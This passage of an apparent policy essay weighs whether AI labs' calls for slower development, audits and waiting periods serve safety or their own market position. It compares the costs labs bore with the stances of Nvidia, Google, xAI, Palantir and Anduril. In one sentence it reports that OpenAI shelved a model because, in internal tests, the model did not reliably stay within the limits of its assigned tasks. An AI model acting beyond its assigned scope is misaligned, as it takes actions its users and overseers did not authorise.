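- Regulators could stop models above certain ability thresholds if their safeguards were too weak.

In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) connects the essay with the Democrats' coming control of Congress, which makes legislation more likely.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that rules for labs with large legal teams let incumbents write those rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei focuses much more on controlling AI than on controlling the officials who could switch it off. Audits and evaluators cost a wealthy lab less, relative to its size, than they cost a newcomer. But rules that apply only to frontier models would not burden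 Le Pogam's company unless it began training them. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would also vary its audit requirements with a company's revenue and resources.

The waiting period could even help followers. If a lab two months ahead of its nearest rival had to wait 60 days before using its new model for research, and the rule exempted the rival's older model, the rival could use that time to catch up. The leader would lose less than two months, because its staff could keep working with earlier models. A cap that froze all labs in their current order would protect the leader far more. Whether a slowdown favors the leading companies therefore depends on how Congress writes it.

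Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, claims that the auditors in Amodei's plan would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Such ties would be a serious problem if labs chose their own auditors, but would matter less if a government agency chose the auditors. Amodei's principles also allow agencies to do the testing themselves.

Thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Providing this access was the first step of the September plan and the one Anthropic could take alone, but it has apparently been harder than the company expected.

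### The costs the labs have borne

Anthropic's defenders can point to sacrifices it made. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It barred each new frontier model from capability research for 14 days. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it also moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the training delay.

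If Anthropic's revenue were going to grow another 45 percent in a quarter, as it did over the summer, delaying that growth by six weeks, almost half the quarter, would cost the company $3 billion to $4 billion in that quarter. The true cost is probably lower, since existing models would keep selling. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, although other news may have moved them.

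The company also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, weeks before the second essay. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

OpenAI gave up more visible sales when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. Caution and commercial interest both favored this decision, at least while the model remained unreliable. OpenAI was already facing scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack, and another attack would have brought lawsuits and angry customers, though a company indifferent to safety might have released the model anyway.

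These costs rebut the simplest version of the charge, that the labs want only their competitors to slow down. But a leading lab could still accept a small delay now to get rules that preserve its position for years. Support for a rule that let rivals catch up would be better evidence of good faith, and the 60-to-90-day wait might turn out to be such a rule.

### Where words and interests part

Several companies' positions align with their business interests. Nvidia sells more chips when labs train more models, and Huang opposes a slowdown. Anthropic faces competition from cheap Chinese models, and Amodei backs three bills to tighten chip controls. Meta's call for labs to use most of their computing power for customers also suits its business.

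Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for slower AI development, even though they have much more to lose from it than from the end of their Pentagon contracts. The prisoner's dilemma explains part of this, but not the delays they accepted before any rule existed. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Thezvi would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, which would help show how much of his objection concerns China.

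OpenAI is also inconsistent, which may reflect disagreement within the company. Altman supports pacing, while Greg Brockman, the company's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, which opposes delays.

Hassabis endorsed the essay in September, but Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google may have been unwilling to stop while competitors carried on, as the July letter predicted. Musk's support is harder to explain as self-protection, because xAI trails Anthropic and OpenAI, and a freeze would tend to keep it behind. But endorsing an essay requires little of him, and a slowdown that bound only the leading companies could help him.

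A slowdown would hurt Palantir less than it would hurt the labs, yet Palantir's executives were among the strongest opponents. They have made these arguments about China for years, so conviction may explain their position more than this year's revenue does. They may also fear that limits on general models would lead to limits on military software, where Palantir has far more at stake.

Anduril had little reason to join the argument about frontier models, since its drones do not need them. It had more reason to speak about the Shenzhen understanding, because a strict reading could rule out weapons that choose their own targets. Palmer Luckey talks freely about the sales to Taiwan that Trump is holding back, but press reports include no comment from him on human control. The understanding has no written text, so he may see nothing definite enough to oppose.
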